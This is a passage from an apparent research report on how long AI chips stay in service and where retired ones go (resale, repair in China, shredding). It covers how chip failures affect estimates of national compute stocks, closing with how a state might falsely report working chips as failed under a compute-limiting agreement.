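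Even so, the contract commits a customer to pay, which makes it better evidence than a general statement about demand. In December 2023 SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, dismissed CoreWeave's talk of eight-year chip lives as "utter nonsense", a judgment that now looks too harsh.

Ma (2025), in *What happens to old AI chips?*, quotes investment analysts who wrote that Google's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were still fully utilized. Zeoli attributes the claim to Alphabet's head of infrastructure. The claim does not cover how many TPUs of that age Google has scrapped.

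Most of the evidence for long service lives has this survivorship problem, because it covers only chips that are still in use. Companies have good reason to announce that an old chip is under contract, but they usually don't announce when they retire chips. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, has said that six-year-old A100s run at full utilization, but her claim, like Google's, leaves out the chips that have been retired. Nvidia and CoreWeave also benefit if people believe that old chips keep earning revenue, because CoreWeave finances its chips with debt and Nvidia wants lenders to accept chips as collateral.

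Market data can suffer from it too. Ornn's occupancy rate for A100s rose from 74% to 90% between March and September 2026. The rate would also rise if owners withdrew idle chips. But the number of A100s on offer grew by 13% over the same months and their rent rose by 20%, so demand probably did increase. Ornn's data cover only chips listed for rent on demand, though, and exclude those that owners had already switched off.

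Cape Fear Advisors caution that the price in a contract renewal may not be what an ordinary customer would pay if the two companies depend on each other. Microsoft provided 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 and also competes with it. To get around these problems, an analyst would need to follow every chip in a cohort, including those that never found a second customer.

### Why rents rose for an old chip

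The H100's rent fell for more than two years and then recovered, although the chip kept getting older.

| Date | H100 rent per hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | over $8 | short-term rental |
| December 2023 | about $2 | best contracts |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | spot index |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | spot index |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | one-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | one-year contract |
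| 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | Ornn's index |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | index of transactions |

The December 2023 figure is from SemiAnalysis, Ornn's price is from 정, and the last row is from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The others are from Zeoli.

Short-term rentals cost much more than long contracts, so comparing the first row with the fifth gives a misleading fall in rent of almost 80%. In December 2023, a few months after short-term rents had passed $8, SemiAnalysis reported that the best deals cost around $2 and that some customers paid more than $3. The fall to $1.70 is 15% from $2 and a little over 40% from $3. Measures of rent still differ. In the week when transactions averaged $2.74, the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes.

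The GPU rental market has tightened since late 2025. In March 2025, Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) described a buyers' market, with more than 100 companies renting out GPUs. AWS cut the price of its H100 servers by up to 45% that June. Prices for one-year contracts reached their lowest point in October, then rose by 38% in five months. By June 2026, according to CFi.CN, on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU, and a buyer who ordered 1,000 new GPUs had to wait 12 to 15 months.

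Even at the low point of $1.70 an hour, operators had no reason to switch off H100s. If an H100 costs about $0.40 an hour to run, as Zeoli assumes, owners were earning more than four times that. But buying a new H100 was barely worthwhile at that price, since Latent Space's *$2 H100s* had calculated in 2024 that a buyer would lose money if the chip rented for less than $1.65.

A shortage of new chips lengthens the economic life of old ones in two ways. Customers who can't get a B200 rent an H100 or A100 instead, which raises R. The operator can't get B200s either, so O falls to zero however much a B200 would earn. A shortage of power has the opposite effect, because each old chip uses power that could run a new one. In 2026 many operators faced both shortages. An operator with 1,000 B200s on order might plan to remove its A100s when they arrive, but until then it has good reason to keep the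 A100s running.

This also explains how cloud companies can be short of electricity and still keep six-year-old chips. *‘2~3년이면 끝’이라던 GPU…6년 된 엔비디아 A100, 2029년까지 돈 번다* (박, 2026) reports that operators tend to move old GPUs to inference and add new ones alongside them.

The shortage may not last. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply of advanced chips, while EconoTimes found that H100 and H200 rents were still rising in late November. If new chips become plentiful, operators short of power will be able to replace their A100s. Those with spare power will keep their A100s until the rent they earn falls close to the cost of running them.

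Ornn's forward prices suggest that analysts expect the A100 to hold its value well. A five-year A100 contract costs 80% as much per hour as a one-month contract, compared with 60% for the H100 and 54% for the B200. The five-year A100 contract would end when the design is more than 11 years old. These prices are analysts' estimates, and nobody has to trade at them.

### Where new chips are scarce

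Export controls can keep O low for a whole country. Suppose an A100 earns $1.20 an hour. At an American site with no spare power, where B200s are available and rent for $6.75, it needs to earn $1.90, so the operator should remove it. In a country that can't import B200s or anything similar, it needs to earn only $0.40, so it stays on. Domestic accelerators can still displace it there, but only if they do enough work per watt and the country makes enough of them.

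Microsoft's treatment of the V100 fits this pattern. Microsoft withdrew the chip from most of its regions in September 2025 and recommended H100 servers as the replacement. In one region in northern China, it will keep V100s available until June 2027, according to its notice for Chinese customers, though its international notice still lists June 2026 for that region. In the Chinese notice, Microsoft recommends the A10, a smaller GPU for graphics and light AI work, instead of the H100, which American export rules bar from China.

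Export controls may not be the only reason for the delay. Microsoft also kept V100s until June 2026 in two regions for the US government and one in India. In Taiwan, where companies can buy current Nvidia chips, the local cloud provider TWSC began to phase out its V100s only at the end of August 2026, according to its *202608 Service Upgrade and Retirement of Selected Old Generation GPU Resource Models*. But the Chinese extension is the longest of these, and the analysts Ma quotes call China's demand for AI chips "insatiable".

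An analyst therefore can't apply a retirement age from American cloud companies to China. Assuming that all V100s go out of use after eight years would leave out ten-year-old chips that customers in China can still rent. Switching a chip off doesn't remove it from the national stock, but a chip in use is less likely to be scrapped or sold abroad. In a country that keeps its chips running for ten years or more, failures will account for a larger share of the losses, and they will increasingly occur at ages for which there are no data on modern accelerators.

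## Where do retired and broken chips go?

When an operator takes an accelerator out of service, it may end up in the operator's storeroom, another company's data center, a repair shop or a shredder. Only some of these routes reduce the national stock, and several make it easy to count a chip twice. Suppose an American cloud company retires 50,000 A100s, sells 30,000 of them to American universities and sells the other 20,000 to a buyer in Malaysia. An analyst who uses only records of new sales will still count all 50,000 in the United States, which is 20,000 too many. If the analyst then adds the used sales, the count rises to 80,000 in the United States and 20,000 in Malaysia, twice the number of chips that exist.

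The last two columns of this table are rough judgments.

| Route | Effect on the national stock | Risk of counting the chip twice | Likely record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other work in the same company | None, unless the chip moves abroad | Low | Company inventory |
| Storage as a spare | None | Low; analysts are more likely to miss it | Company inventory |
| Resale at home | None | High if analysts add used sales to new ones | Invoice |
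| Resale abroad | One fewer here, one more there | High, since both countries may count it | Invoice and customs entry, unless smuggled |
| Warranty return | None if a replacement arrives | Low; sales data may omit the replacement | Manufacturer's file |
| Repair | None if it works, one fewer if it fails | Moderate if the owner then resells the chip | Repair shop's file |
| Removal of parts | One fewer, unless the processor package goes onto another board | Moderate, since the rebuilt card can pass for an extra one | Repair shop's file, if any |
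| Shredding | One fewer | None, but past sales totals still include it | Disposal firm's certificate |

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has reused, stored or sold its old hardware. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) quotes a filing in which Amazon reported retiring some servers and networking equipment early, mainly in late 2024. The filing doesn't show whether the servers contained GPUs or were sold.

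Some retired chips sit idle. In Vincent (2026), *AI's GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*, Linda Li of Re-Teck, a company that handles used electronics, argues that operators should plan a chip's second use before installing it, or they may be left with valuable hardware that nobody is using. Breaking up a server makes this more likely. Many A100s are modules that fit only a special server board, and IntuitionLabs quotes a forum user who had seen them for as little as $2,500 because most people "can't do anything with them". Such modules are still part of the national stock even if they sit unused.

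### What used chips cost

In July 2026 Compute Exchange, a company that helps customers reserve GPU capacity in data centers, opened a market for used GPUs, mainly H100s and A100s. According to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026), buyers submit a request and the company matches them with a seller. Compute Exchange said requests had ranged from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs, but did not say how many requests led to a sale.

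That October, Core 4 Solutions listed a much larger lot than most on eBay. It asked $59.7 million for 300 racks of decommissioned equipment with 9,600 A100s and 4,200 server processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. The asking price works out at about $6,200 per A100, including the racks and everything in them, but a buyer might pay much less.

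The table compares this listing with estimates from Compute Exchange and from *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026) by Barkr, which values GPUs and other assets for lenders. The Compute Exchange and V100S prices are from IntuitionLabs.

| Date | Used hardware | Price per GPU | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | V100S, 32 GB | $530–800 | forum posts |
| April 2026 | A100 | $10,000–15,000 | Barkr's estimate |
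| Third quarter of 2026 | A100, 80 GB | $7,000–9,500 | Compute Exchange's indicative range |
| October 2026 | A100, in complete racks | $6,200 | eBay asking price |
| April 2026 | H100, 80 GB | $25,000–30,000 | Barkr's estimate |
| Third quarter of 2026 | H100 server module | $22,000–27,000 | Compute Exchange's indicative range |

The April and October A100 figures measure different things, so they don't establish that prices fell steeply. Prices also vary widely at any one time. In early 2026, Hashrate Index, which publishes hardware prices, found A100s priced from $7,800 to $18,900, and a used board with eight of them for $14,500, or about $1,800 each. The median asking price for a refurbished H100 server in Hashrate Index's *Announcement* is $246,000, or 76% of the price of a new one.

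Some B200s now resell for more than they cost new. A Russian news report from September, *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin. ИИ-ускорители Nvidia B200 сейчас продаются дороже* (MPAK, 2026), cites the price-data company Silicon Data, which put the B200's resale value at 158% of its launch price. By the same data, the H100 was still worth more than half its launch price after four years, while the A100 had fallen to 25% of its launch price.

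Carmen Li, who founded Silicon Data, is also chief executive of Compute Exchange, which benefits if people believe that used GPUs hold their value. The two companies' A100 figures are hard to reconcile. If $7,000 is 25% of the launch price, an 80 GB A100 would have cost $28,000 new, but IntuitionLabs gives a list price of $10,000–12,000 for a new 40 GB A100.

The B200 figure is weak evidence about retired chips in any case. Barkr found that the first Blackwell chips on the resale market, in early 2026, came mainly from canceled orders and short leases that had passed to new customers. New GPUs had a wait of a year or more, so buyers were presumably paying extra to get one immediately. Some chips sold as used have never even been opened. IntuitionLabs found a seller offering three H100s still in their boxes for $18,000 each. An analyst who counts every resale as a retirement will therefore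 overestimate the number of chips retired.

### Could the market absorb many more?

Mihir Kshirsagar, who favors a chip life of two or three years, doubts that there are many buyers for used chips. Nvidia had replied to such critics that chips move from training to inference and then to less demanding work, with a new buyer at each step. Kshirsagar argues in *AI Chip Lifespans* (Princeton CITP, December 2025) that this can support the companies' depreciation schedules only if there are enough buyers, new chips don't arrive faster than those buyers can take the old ones, and rents for old chips reflect strong demand.

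Kshirsagar thinks there are too few buyers for used AI chips. Nvidia sells more than $115 billion of data-center hardware a year, while most businesses rent computing power instead of running their own servers. Anyone who buys a used H100 also needs power, cooling and staff, and the companies that have these are often the ones trying to sell. He also expects each new generation of chips to reduce the value of older ones, because it offers more computation for the money, even though Nvidia hasn't cut its prices. He compares this to Tesla, whose used cars lost 25–30% of their value a year after it cut the price of new ones.

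The argument about rents has held up worst. In mid-December 2025, an H100 rented for $2.10 an hour and an A100 for $1.35. Kshirsagar took these rents to be little more than the cost of running the chips. But if Zeoli's running-cost estimate of $0.40 an hour is right, the A100 rented for more than three times what it cost to run. Rents have risen since. Others were pessimistic too. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* says most observers had expected rents to keep falling steeply.

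Resale prices may not follow rents closely. Barkr's index of used GPU prices reached a record in March 2026, 18% above its level in July 2024, although H100 rents had fallen by 60–70% from their peak. Barkr attributes this to some companies wanting to own their hardware, for instance to keep control of their data, and being willing to pay for it even when renting is cheap. Barkr's business depends on lenders accepting GPUs as collateral, so it has a reason to emphasize stable prices.

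Prices in 2026 don't show whether there would be enough buyers in a glut. New chips were scarce and operators kept their old ones, so relatively few reached the used market. AWS, for example, said it had kept nearly all its A100s. Prices will be better evidence once operators retire H100s in large numbers, which may happen just as new chips become plentiful. Someone also tried to sell 9,600 A100s on eBay, which weakly suggests that the seller had no buyer lined up.

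Kshirsagar's argument is about prices, and he expects old chips "will find buyers". If an A100 sells for $1,000 instead of $7,000, the owner loses money, but the chip stays in somebody's stock. Owners would have a financial reason to scrap working chips only if the price fell below the cost of removing, testing and shipping them. Even the older V100S still sells for more than $500.

### Old chips in China

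Used chips matter most to a national count in China, where export controls make replacements hard to get. By June 2026, the price of a five-year-old A100 server there had risen from about 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000 yuan (roughly $82,000), according to James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. James, drawing on the Financial Times, links the rise to the smuggling crackdown and a freeze at Chinese customs. Some buyers turned to gaming GPUs instead.

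Newer hardware became even more expensive. A server with B300s, a more powerful version of the B200, cost about $1 million in China in April, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. By December the black-market price had reached $3 million, according to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. Resellers in Shenzhen had run out of B300 servers by then, so customers who wanted hardware immediately had to settle for H200s, H100s or even A100s. In November the United States also stopped Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely in foreign data centers, which gave them another reason to keep old chips in China running.

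Retired American A100s sell for more in China, but smugglers can earn far more from new servers and will prefer to bring those in. If the Chinese A100 server holds eight GPUs, it costs about $10,000 per GPU, compared with $6,200 in the eBay listing. That is a difference of about $32,000 per server, before any costs. Hashrate Index gives a median asking price of $544,280 for a new B300 server, about $2.5 million less than the $3 million one can sell for in China. These prices come from different dates and some are asking prices, but the gap is large enough that the conclusion probably holds.

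Most A100s on sale in Shenzhen therefore probably came from within China. If so, their resale moves chips between Chinese owners without adding to the national stock. Even if all 9,600 A100s from the eBay listing reached China, they would add only about 3,100 H100-equivalents, less than 0.5% of Epoch AI's central estimate of the capacity smuggled in through 2025.

Sales like these are also hard to trace. The Standard's sources said many Chinese technology companies avoid keeping Nvidia hardware on their own books for fear of American sanctions. The company that uses a chip may therefore not be its owner on paper. An analyst who surveys both users and owners can count the same server twice, or miss it if both deny having it.

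### The repair trade

Nvidia can't legally repair or replace restricted chips in China, so independent shops do the repairs. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (BNN Bloomberg, July 2025), a Reuters report, found about a dozen such firms. Two firms in Shenzhen told Reuters they mostly fixed H100s, along with A100s and other chips. One could repair up to 500 AI chips a month and the other up to 200, so together they could repair at most 8,400 a year.

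TechRadar's *Potentially tens of thousands of faulty Nvidia AI chips* extrapolates from these figures to the whole trade. If all twelve firms repaired 500 chips a month, they would fix 72,000 a year, but only one firm claimed to repair that many.

Even 8,400 repairs a year would match the number of permanent failures in a stock of 840,000 chips at the central loss rate of 1% a year. The comparison is rough, since many repairs are minor and the same chip may be repaired more than once.

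Industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs a repair. This range is not a lifespan, because a repaired chip returns to service. The range may also mostly reflect which chips existed at the time. In July 2025 the oldest A100s were about five years old and no H100 was yet three, so no repair shop could have seen either fail after seven years. Repairers also rarely see chips that never break.

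Higher prices for used A100s give owners more reason to repair a faulty one instead of throwing it away. The first firm charged 10,000–20,000 yuan to repair a GPU. When an A100 server cost 200,000 yuan, or 25,000 per GPU if it held eight, a repair cost 40–80% of the price of a used replacement. Now that a server costs 600,000 yuan, the same repair costs 13–27%.

Repairs could mean that China permanently loses fewer chips than replacement counts from American supercomputers suggest, because a Shenzhen shop may repair a GPU that an American operator would replace. But an American owner usually gets a new GPU if one fails under warranty, which normally lasts three years, while a Chinese owner of a restricted chip gets no replacement if the repair fails. BNN Bloomberg gives no success rate for repairs, so it's unclear which effect is larger. For now, an analyst might reasonably use the same central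 loss rate for China as for the United States, with a wider range.

### What refurbishing can fix

Refurbishing a server means cleaning and testing it, replacing bad parts and selling it again, often with a short warranty. Resellers commonly start with a burn-in test, which runs the hardware under sustained heavy load to expose weak parts. One of the Shenzhen firms checks its repairs in a simulated customer data center that can hold 256 servers. According to BNN Bloomberg, the usual services include testing software, repairing fans, and diagnosing and fixing faults in circuit boards and memory.

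Most parts around the processor package can be replaced. A technician can swap fans, drives, power supplies and host processors, and a skilled one can replace a failed resistor or voltage regulator on the board. If a board is beyond repair but its processor still works, a shop can move the processor to another board. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes Chinese repair shops that salvage chips from dead boards and rebuild some cards with more memory than Nvidia offers.

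Adding memory is practical when the memory chips are mounted separately on the board, as they are on gaming cards. An H100's memory is inside the package, so a shop can't simply solder on more. Reuters doesn't say how the Shenzhen firms repair memory faults in such chips. The firms might reset the GPU so that it swaps in spare memory rows, or replace the whole accelerator with one from another server.

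Refurbishing also can't reverse the wear inside the die or restore spare memory rows that the GPU has already used. A burn-in test can find a chip that is about to fail, but it may miss one that only occasionally returns a wrong answer.

A refurbished chip's history becomes harder to follow with each sale. IntuitionLabs quotes two American resellers, ServerMonkey and Alta Technologies, whose longer warranties cover only the first buyer. If that buyer sells the GPU and it later fails, the new owner has no warranty claim against the reseller, which may never learn of the failure. The reseller's warranty records would then make its GPUs look more reliable than they are.

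### When owners shred working chips

An owner might destroy working hardware to protect data or because a contract requires it. But most of the data is on a server's storage drives, and an accelerator's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so it makes sense to destroy the drives and sell the rest. Maxicom, a Singapore company that buys used AI hardware, promises to destroy the drives in H100 servers before any of the equipment leaves the country.

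Shredding chips as a precaution is also expensive at 2026 prices. Destroying the 9,600 A100s on eBay would mean losing as much as $60 million in sales, compared with $5–8 million for the same number of V100S cards. Few owners are likely to have shredded working A100s or H100s in 2026, though a large cloud company with strict security rules could be an exception. Owners have much less to lose by shredding chips that have failed beyond repair.

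In principle, shredding leaves better evidence than the other routes. A disposal firm normally gives the owner a certificate, ideally with the serial number of each item, but the certificate's reliability depends on the firm. It may also list a whole server without identifying the accelerators inside. If technicians had already removed the server's eight GPUs to use as spares, the certificate could list the server as destroyed even though all eight GPUs still worked.

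## How much do losses change an estimate of a national stock?

Owners rarely shred working accelerators, so most chips that leave a country's stock probably fail or are exported. An analyst who knows roughly when the chips arrived can estimate the failures by applying a loss rate to each year's purchases. For China, the central rate given earlier (1% a year for the first four years, then 2%) removes only about 1.4% of the computing capacity thought to be in the country, which is far less than the uncertainty about smuggling. Losses would matter much more if the supply of new chips stopped.

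### What current estimates assume

Epoch AI counts Nvidia's sales only from 2022 onward, citing rapid sales growth and a typical chip life of "likely between 3-6 years". A footnote cites a separate analysis for that range. It is unclear whether the range refers to physical or economic life. Epoch AI uses it only to decide when to start counting, and keeps every chip sold since 2022 in the total regardless of age.

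An older Epoch AI series on Nvidia chips, which ends in 2024, does seem to have removed some chips. The capacity of Volta chips, the V100's generation, drops by about a quarter between late 2022 and mid-2023, then stays level for more than a year even as the chips age. No simple rule about age would produce that pattern, so the series doesn't help much in estimating a loss rate.

Starting the count in 2022 also leaves out older chips that still work. In the older series, all the Nvidia chips in use by late 2021 had about a ninth of the capacity that the Hopper generation reached three years later. Nvidia sold about 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China through October 2025, so the missing chips probably add up to no more than 440,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2% of the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI counts through 2025. Ignoring failures of 1% a year would overstate the same total by about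 1%, so the two omissions partly cancel out.

In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that China had 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 1 million of these are in foreign data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power, and the other 1.8 million are in China. When a chip abroad fails, it reduces the stock of Malaysia or another host country, but China's access may not change because the cloud company may well replace the chip. ChinaTalk doesn't account for burnt-out chips. It also omits the V100s that customers in China can still rent, because its list of Nvidia chips starts with the A100.

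ChinaTalk checked this total by estimating how much work China's AI industry does, which implied at least 558,000 H100-equivalents of deployed chips. It then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has ever acquired are in use at a given moment, and dividing by that share again gave 2.8 million. A share of 10% would have given 5.6 million, and 30% would have given 1.9 million. This method counts broken chips as idle, so the agreement between the two estimates is not evidence that losses are small.

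### Adding up the cohorts

A cohort is all the chips that a country acquires in one period. If the country exports none, its stock is the sum of what remains of each cohort:

stock in year *T* = Σ A(t) × s(T − t)

A(t) is the number of chips acquired in year *t*, and s(T − t) is the share of them still working at their present age.

When the loss rate is low and constant, the share of chips lost is roughly the yearly rate multiplied by the chips' average age, so an analyst can often estimate the loss from those two numbers. Suppose a country bought 100,000 chips three years ago, 200,000 two years ago and 400,000 one year ago. The average age of these chips is 1.57 years. If 1% of the survivors fail each year, the country has 97,030 + 196,020 + 396,000 = 689,050 left, and has lost 1.6% of the 700,000 it bought.

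Fast growth keeps the average age low. If total sales to date grow *g*-fold every year, the total *k* years ago was g^(−k) of today's, and every chip in it is now more than *k* years old. So

share older than *k* years = g^(−k)

The average age under steady growth is 1 ÷ ln *g* years. With a constant yearly loss rate *r*, the share of all chips ever sold that have failed is

m ÷ (ln g + m), where m = −ln(1 − r)

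| Yearly growth in total sales | Average age | Over 3 years old | Over 6 years old | Failed, at 1% a year | Failed, at 9% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 0.8 years | 2.8% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 7% |
| 2.5-fold | 1.1 years | 6.4% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 9% |
| 1.5-fold | 2.5 years | 30% | 9% | 2.4% | 19% |
| 1.2-fold | 5.5 years | 58% | 33% | 5.2% | 34% |

The world's computing capacity has been growing at rates near the top of this table. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, put the growth at 3.3-fold a year since 2022. More recently, Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, put it at 2.6-fold over a year. At 2.6-fold a year, 5.7% of capacity is more than three years old and 0.3% is more than six. Epoch AI's world total is therefore about the same whether chips last three years or six.

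Additions of new capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Some evidence suggests that this growth rate has been falling, but the decline isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. If growth fell to 1.5-fold a year and stayed there, the choice between assuming a three-year and a six-year chip life would eventually change the total by about 20 percentage points.

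A chip generation's share of total capacity can fall while its own capacity grows, and this is easily mistaken for loss. In the older Epoch AI series, Ampere chips, mostly A100s, fell from 87% of Nvidia's total capacity in late 2022 to 21% two years later. Ampere capacity rose by about 11% over those two years, and its share fell only because Hopper capacity grew much faster.

The formula also works for the number of chips, using the growth rate of that number. This is usually lower than the growth rate of capacity because newer chips are more powerful. If a country's capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and its number of chips grows 1.5-fold, chips over three years old make up 6% of the capacity and 30% of the chips.

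### Failures among China's chips

ChinaTalk gives enough detail for a rough cohort calculation. The table below covers chips inside China in April 2026. The average ages are estimates based on the dates each type was on sale, and the age of the domestic chips is the least certain. The high rate, 3% a year for four years and then 5%, is the upper end of the range given earlier.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Average age | Lost, central rate | Lost, high rate | Lost, 9% a year |
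|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and AMD's MI250X, 2020–22 | 63,000 | 4.6 years | 3,200 | 8,900 | 22,200 |
| A800 and H800, 2022–23 | 155,000 | 3.0 years | 4,600 | 13,500 | 38,100 |
| H20 and AMD's MI308X, 2024–25 | 245,000 | 1.6 years | 3,900 | 11,700 | 34,300 |
| Smuggled, 2024–25 | 452,000 | 1.1 years | 4,800 | 14,300 | 42,600 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 1.0 years | 9,400 | 28,100 | 84,200 |
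| Total | 1,819,000 | 1.4 years | 25,900 | 76,500 | 221,400 |

The central estimate of losses is 1.4% of the capacity in the country, and the high estimate is 4.2%. Even a loss rate of 9% a year, derived from Meta's interruptions, would have removed only 12% so far, because most of the capacity is too new to have failed. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2025 production equalled about 530,000 H100s. That production and the chips ChinaTalk thinks were smuggled in that year make up nearly half of the total capacity.

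An estimate made in December 2026 that assumes a fixed chip lifespan of three years would exclude everything China bought before November 2023: 197,789 A100s, 121,077 A800s (a version of the A100 made for China with slower links between chips) and 116,423 H800s. Together these equal about 217,000 H100-equivalents, which is 12% of the April total and more than eight times the central estimate of failures. Assuming a six-year lifespan would exclude only the A100s bought in 2020.

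Writing off those chips would also distort estimates of what China can do with the rest. In most countries old chips are weaker than new ones, but export controls partly reversed this in China. The A100s, A800s and H800s make up about 10% of the chips that China bought legally or made itself, but 16% of their capacity, because the later H20 and many domestic designs do less arithmetic. ChinaTalk names the H800 among the best chips China has for training large models. It estimates that China needs about 128,000 H100-equivalents for training, and the H800s alone provide 116,000.

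Ordinary failures affect an estimate of China's stock much less than other uncertainties do. ChinaTalk's 90% range for smuggled chips runs from 193,500 to 1,345,000 H100-equivalents, a spread about 44 times the central estimate of losses. ChinaTalk raised its central figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000, a change larger than all the failures to date, after prosecutors' allegations about a $2.6 billion smuggling plot by Supermicro executives became public.

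Newer reports suggest that even 452,000 may be too low. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that, according to SemiAnalysis's data, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100 draws about 700 watts, and a data center uses roughly twice that per chip, so 1.5 gigawatts could supply about 1.1 million H100s and their supporting equipment. If the figure covers only the chips, the number doubles. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS, traces the ownership of one "$4.6B chip importer" already under American scrutiny. If a tenth of that sum had bought B200s for China at $40,000 each, they would add about 29,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the central estimate of China's total losses to failure.

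Domestic production is uncertain too. Epoch AI's best estimate is that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while the US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000. The department may have counted only chips made entirely within China, but the 600,000-chip gap is still several times the number likely to have failed in all of China.

A serious defect in one chip model could cause losses large enough to matter now, and outsiders might not hear about it for years. If Huawei's Ascend 910C had a defect as bad as Titan's, and China lost between a fifth and a half of those chips, it would lose 100,000 to 250,000 H100-equivalents, or 5–14% of the capacity in the country.

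An analyst should still subtract ordinary failures, because leaving them out always makes the total too high, whereas smuggling estimates can be wrong in either direction.

### What an outsider can learn from one company

The cohort method needs purchase dates, which companies rarely publish. In November 2026, Rajgopal tested how much an outsider can work out without them by reconstructing Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data, and he published all his assumptions in a spreadsheet. He chose Meta because it has revealed more about its chip numbers than its rivals have, and because it doesn't rent computing power to outsiders, which makes its figures easier to interpret.

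Meta does not own all the chips it uses. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, it has signed deals to rent computing power from Google and CoreWeave, and it will share ownership of its planned Hyperion data center. Meta also disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips, which it designs itself. Epoch AI thinks most are older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Meta's fleet could therefore look older if its average age is calculated per chip than if it is weighted by computing power.

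A reconstruction like Rajgopal's can give a reasonable picture of when chips arrived, but losses are much harder to estimate. Suppose a company reports 600,000 chips in service at the start of the year and 980,000 at the end, and an outsider estimates that it bought 400,000 in between. These figures imply that 20,000 chips left service. But if the purchase estimate could be off by 10%, or 40,000 chips, the true number could be anything from zero to 60,000. The 20,000 might also include chips that the company sold or put in storage.

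Errors in purchase estimates are often bigger than 10%. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, but Amazon then disclosed a figure of 1.4 million. Failures at 1% a year would take more than 50 years to reduce a stock by the same proportion. Epoch AI's model of Nvidia's sales was closer, at about 15% below the number of Blackwell GPUs that Nvidia said it had shipped.

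Counting a chip's age from its sale date can also overstate its wear, since months may pass before anyone switches it on. If 1% of chips fail each year, a three-month delay hardly changes the estimate. It would matter more if chips wore out quickly after a certain age.

Rajgopal wants companies to give investors enough information to judge how well old chips hold up. For a stock estimate, the most useful disclosure would be a table of chips by model and quarter of purchase, with the numbers in use, in storage, sold and failed. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, so five tables would cover most of it. The tables would also need to list the chips by country, since all five companies could have data centers abroad.

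### When the supply of new chips stops

Losses matter more to an estimate once the stock stops growing. Supply might stop because an international agreement halts chip production, or because a country that makes no accelerators can no longer import them. After that, no new chips arrive to lower the stock's average age or replace the chips that fail.

The table shows how many of a million new chips would remain. The last two columns assume that every chip disappears at a fixed age.

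| Years without new supply | 1% loss a year | 3% loss a year | 9% loss a year | Three-year life | Six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 980,000 | 941,000 | 828,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 5 | 951,000 | 859,000 | 624,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 904,000 | 737,000 | 389,000 | 0 | 0 |

After five years without new chips, 95% of a country's stock remains at a 1% annual loss rate and 62% at 9%, a difference of about 327,000 chips per million. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the gap between the two rates is only about 82,000 per million. The fixed lifespans cause little error in a world total today, but they are useless for a country that gets no new chips. An analyst using a three-year life would conclude that the country had no accelerators left when it probably still had more than nine in ten.

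The chips in a real country wouldn't all be new when supply stopped. China's were about 1.4 years old on average in April 2026, weighted by capacity. If China received and made no more chips after that date, about 93% of its working capacity would be left five years later at the central rates, with a range of 82% to 98%. The loss would be between 36,000 and 330,000 of 1.8 million H100-equivalents. The loss rate would then be one of the larger uncertainties in the estimate, though perhaps still smaller than the uncertainty about smuggling.

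Even that range may be too narrow. By the end of the five years, the average chip would be more than six years old, and nobody has yet observed large numbers of H100s or Ascend 910Cs at that age. If failures from wear rise sharply around then, as they did with Titan's resistors, the central rates would be far too low. Owners would also repair chips they now throw away, and perhaps run chips more slowly to reduce strain, but they would get no replacements from the manufacturer. It's hard to know which effect would be larger.

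China's legally imported A100s are a small example of halted supply, because American rules banned further sales in October 2022. If ChinaTalk is right that China bought 197,789 of them, about 185,000 should still work in December 2026, with a range from 164,000 to 194,000. At a loss rate of 9% a year, only about 121,000 would be left. ChinaTalk considers its A100 figure one of the least certain for legal purchases, so the true number could easily fall outside that range because of an error in the purchase figure alone. Since purchases have ended and losses continue, the estimate depends more on the loss rate each year. The longer a halt lasts, the more working chips a government could also plausibly declare dead.

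## Could retired chips be quietly returned to service?

An agreement that limits how many accelerators a state may run needs a way to remove failed chips from the state's declared total, and a government could abuse it by reporting working chips as failed. Suppose a state declares 500,000 accelerators and reports a year later that 25,000 of them have failed and been shredded. If 20,000 of those still work, the state has enough undeclared chips for a large cluster.

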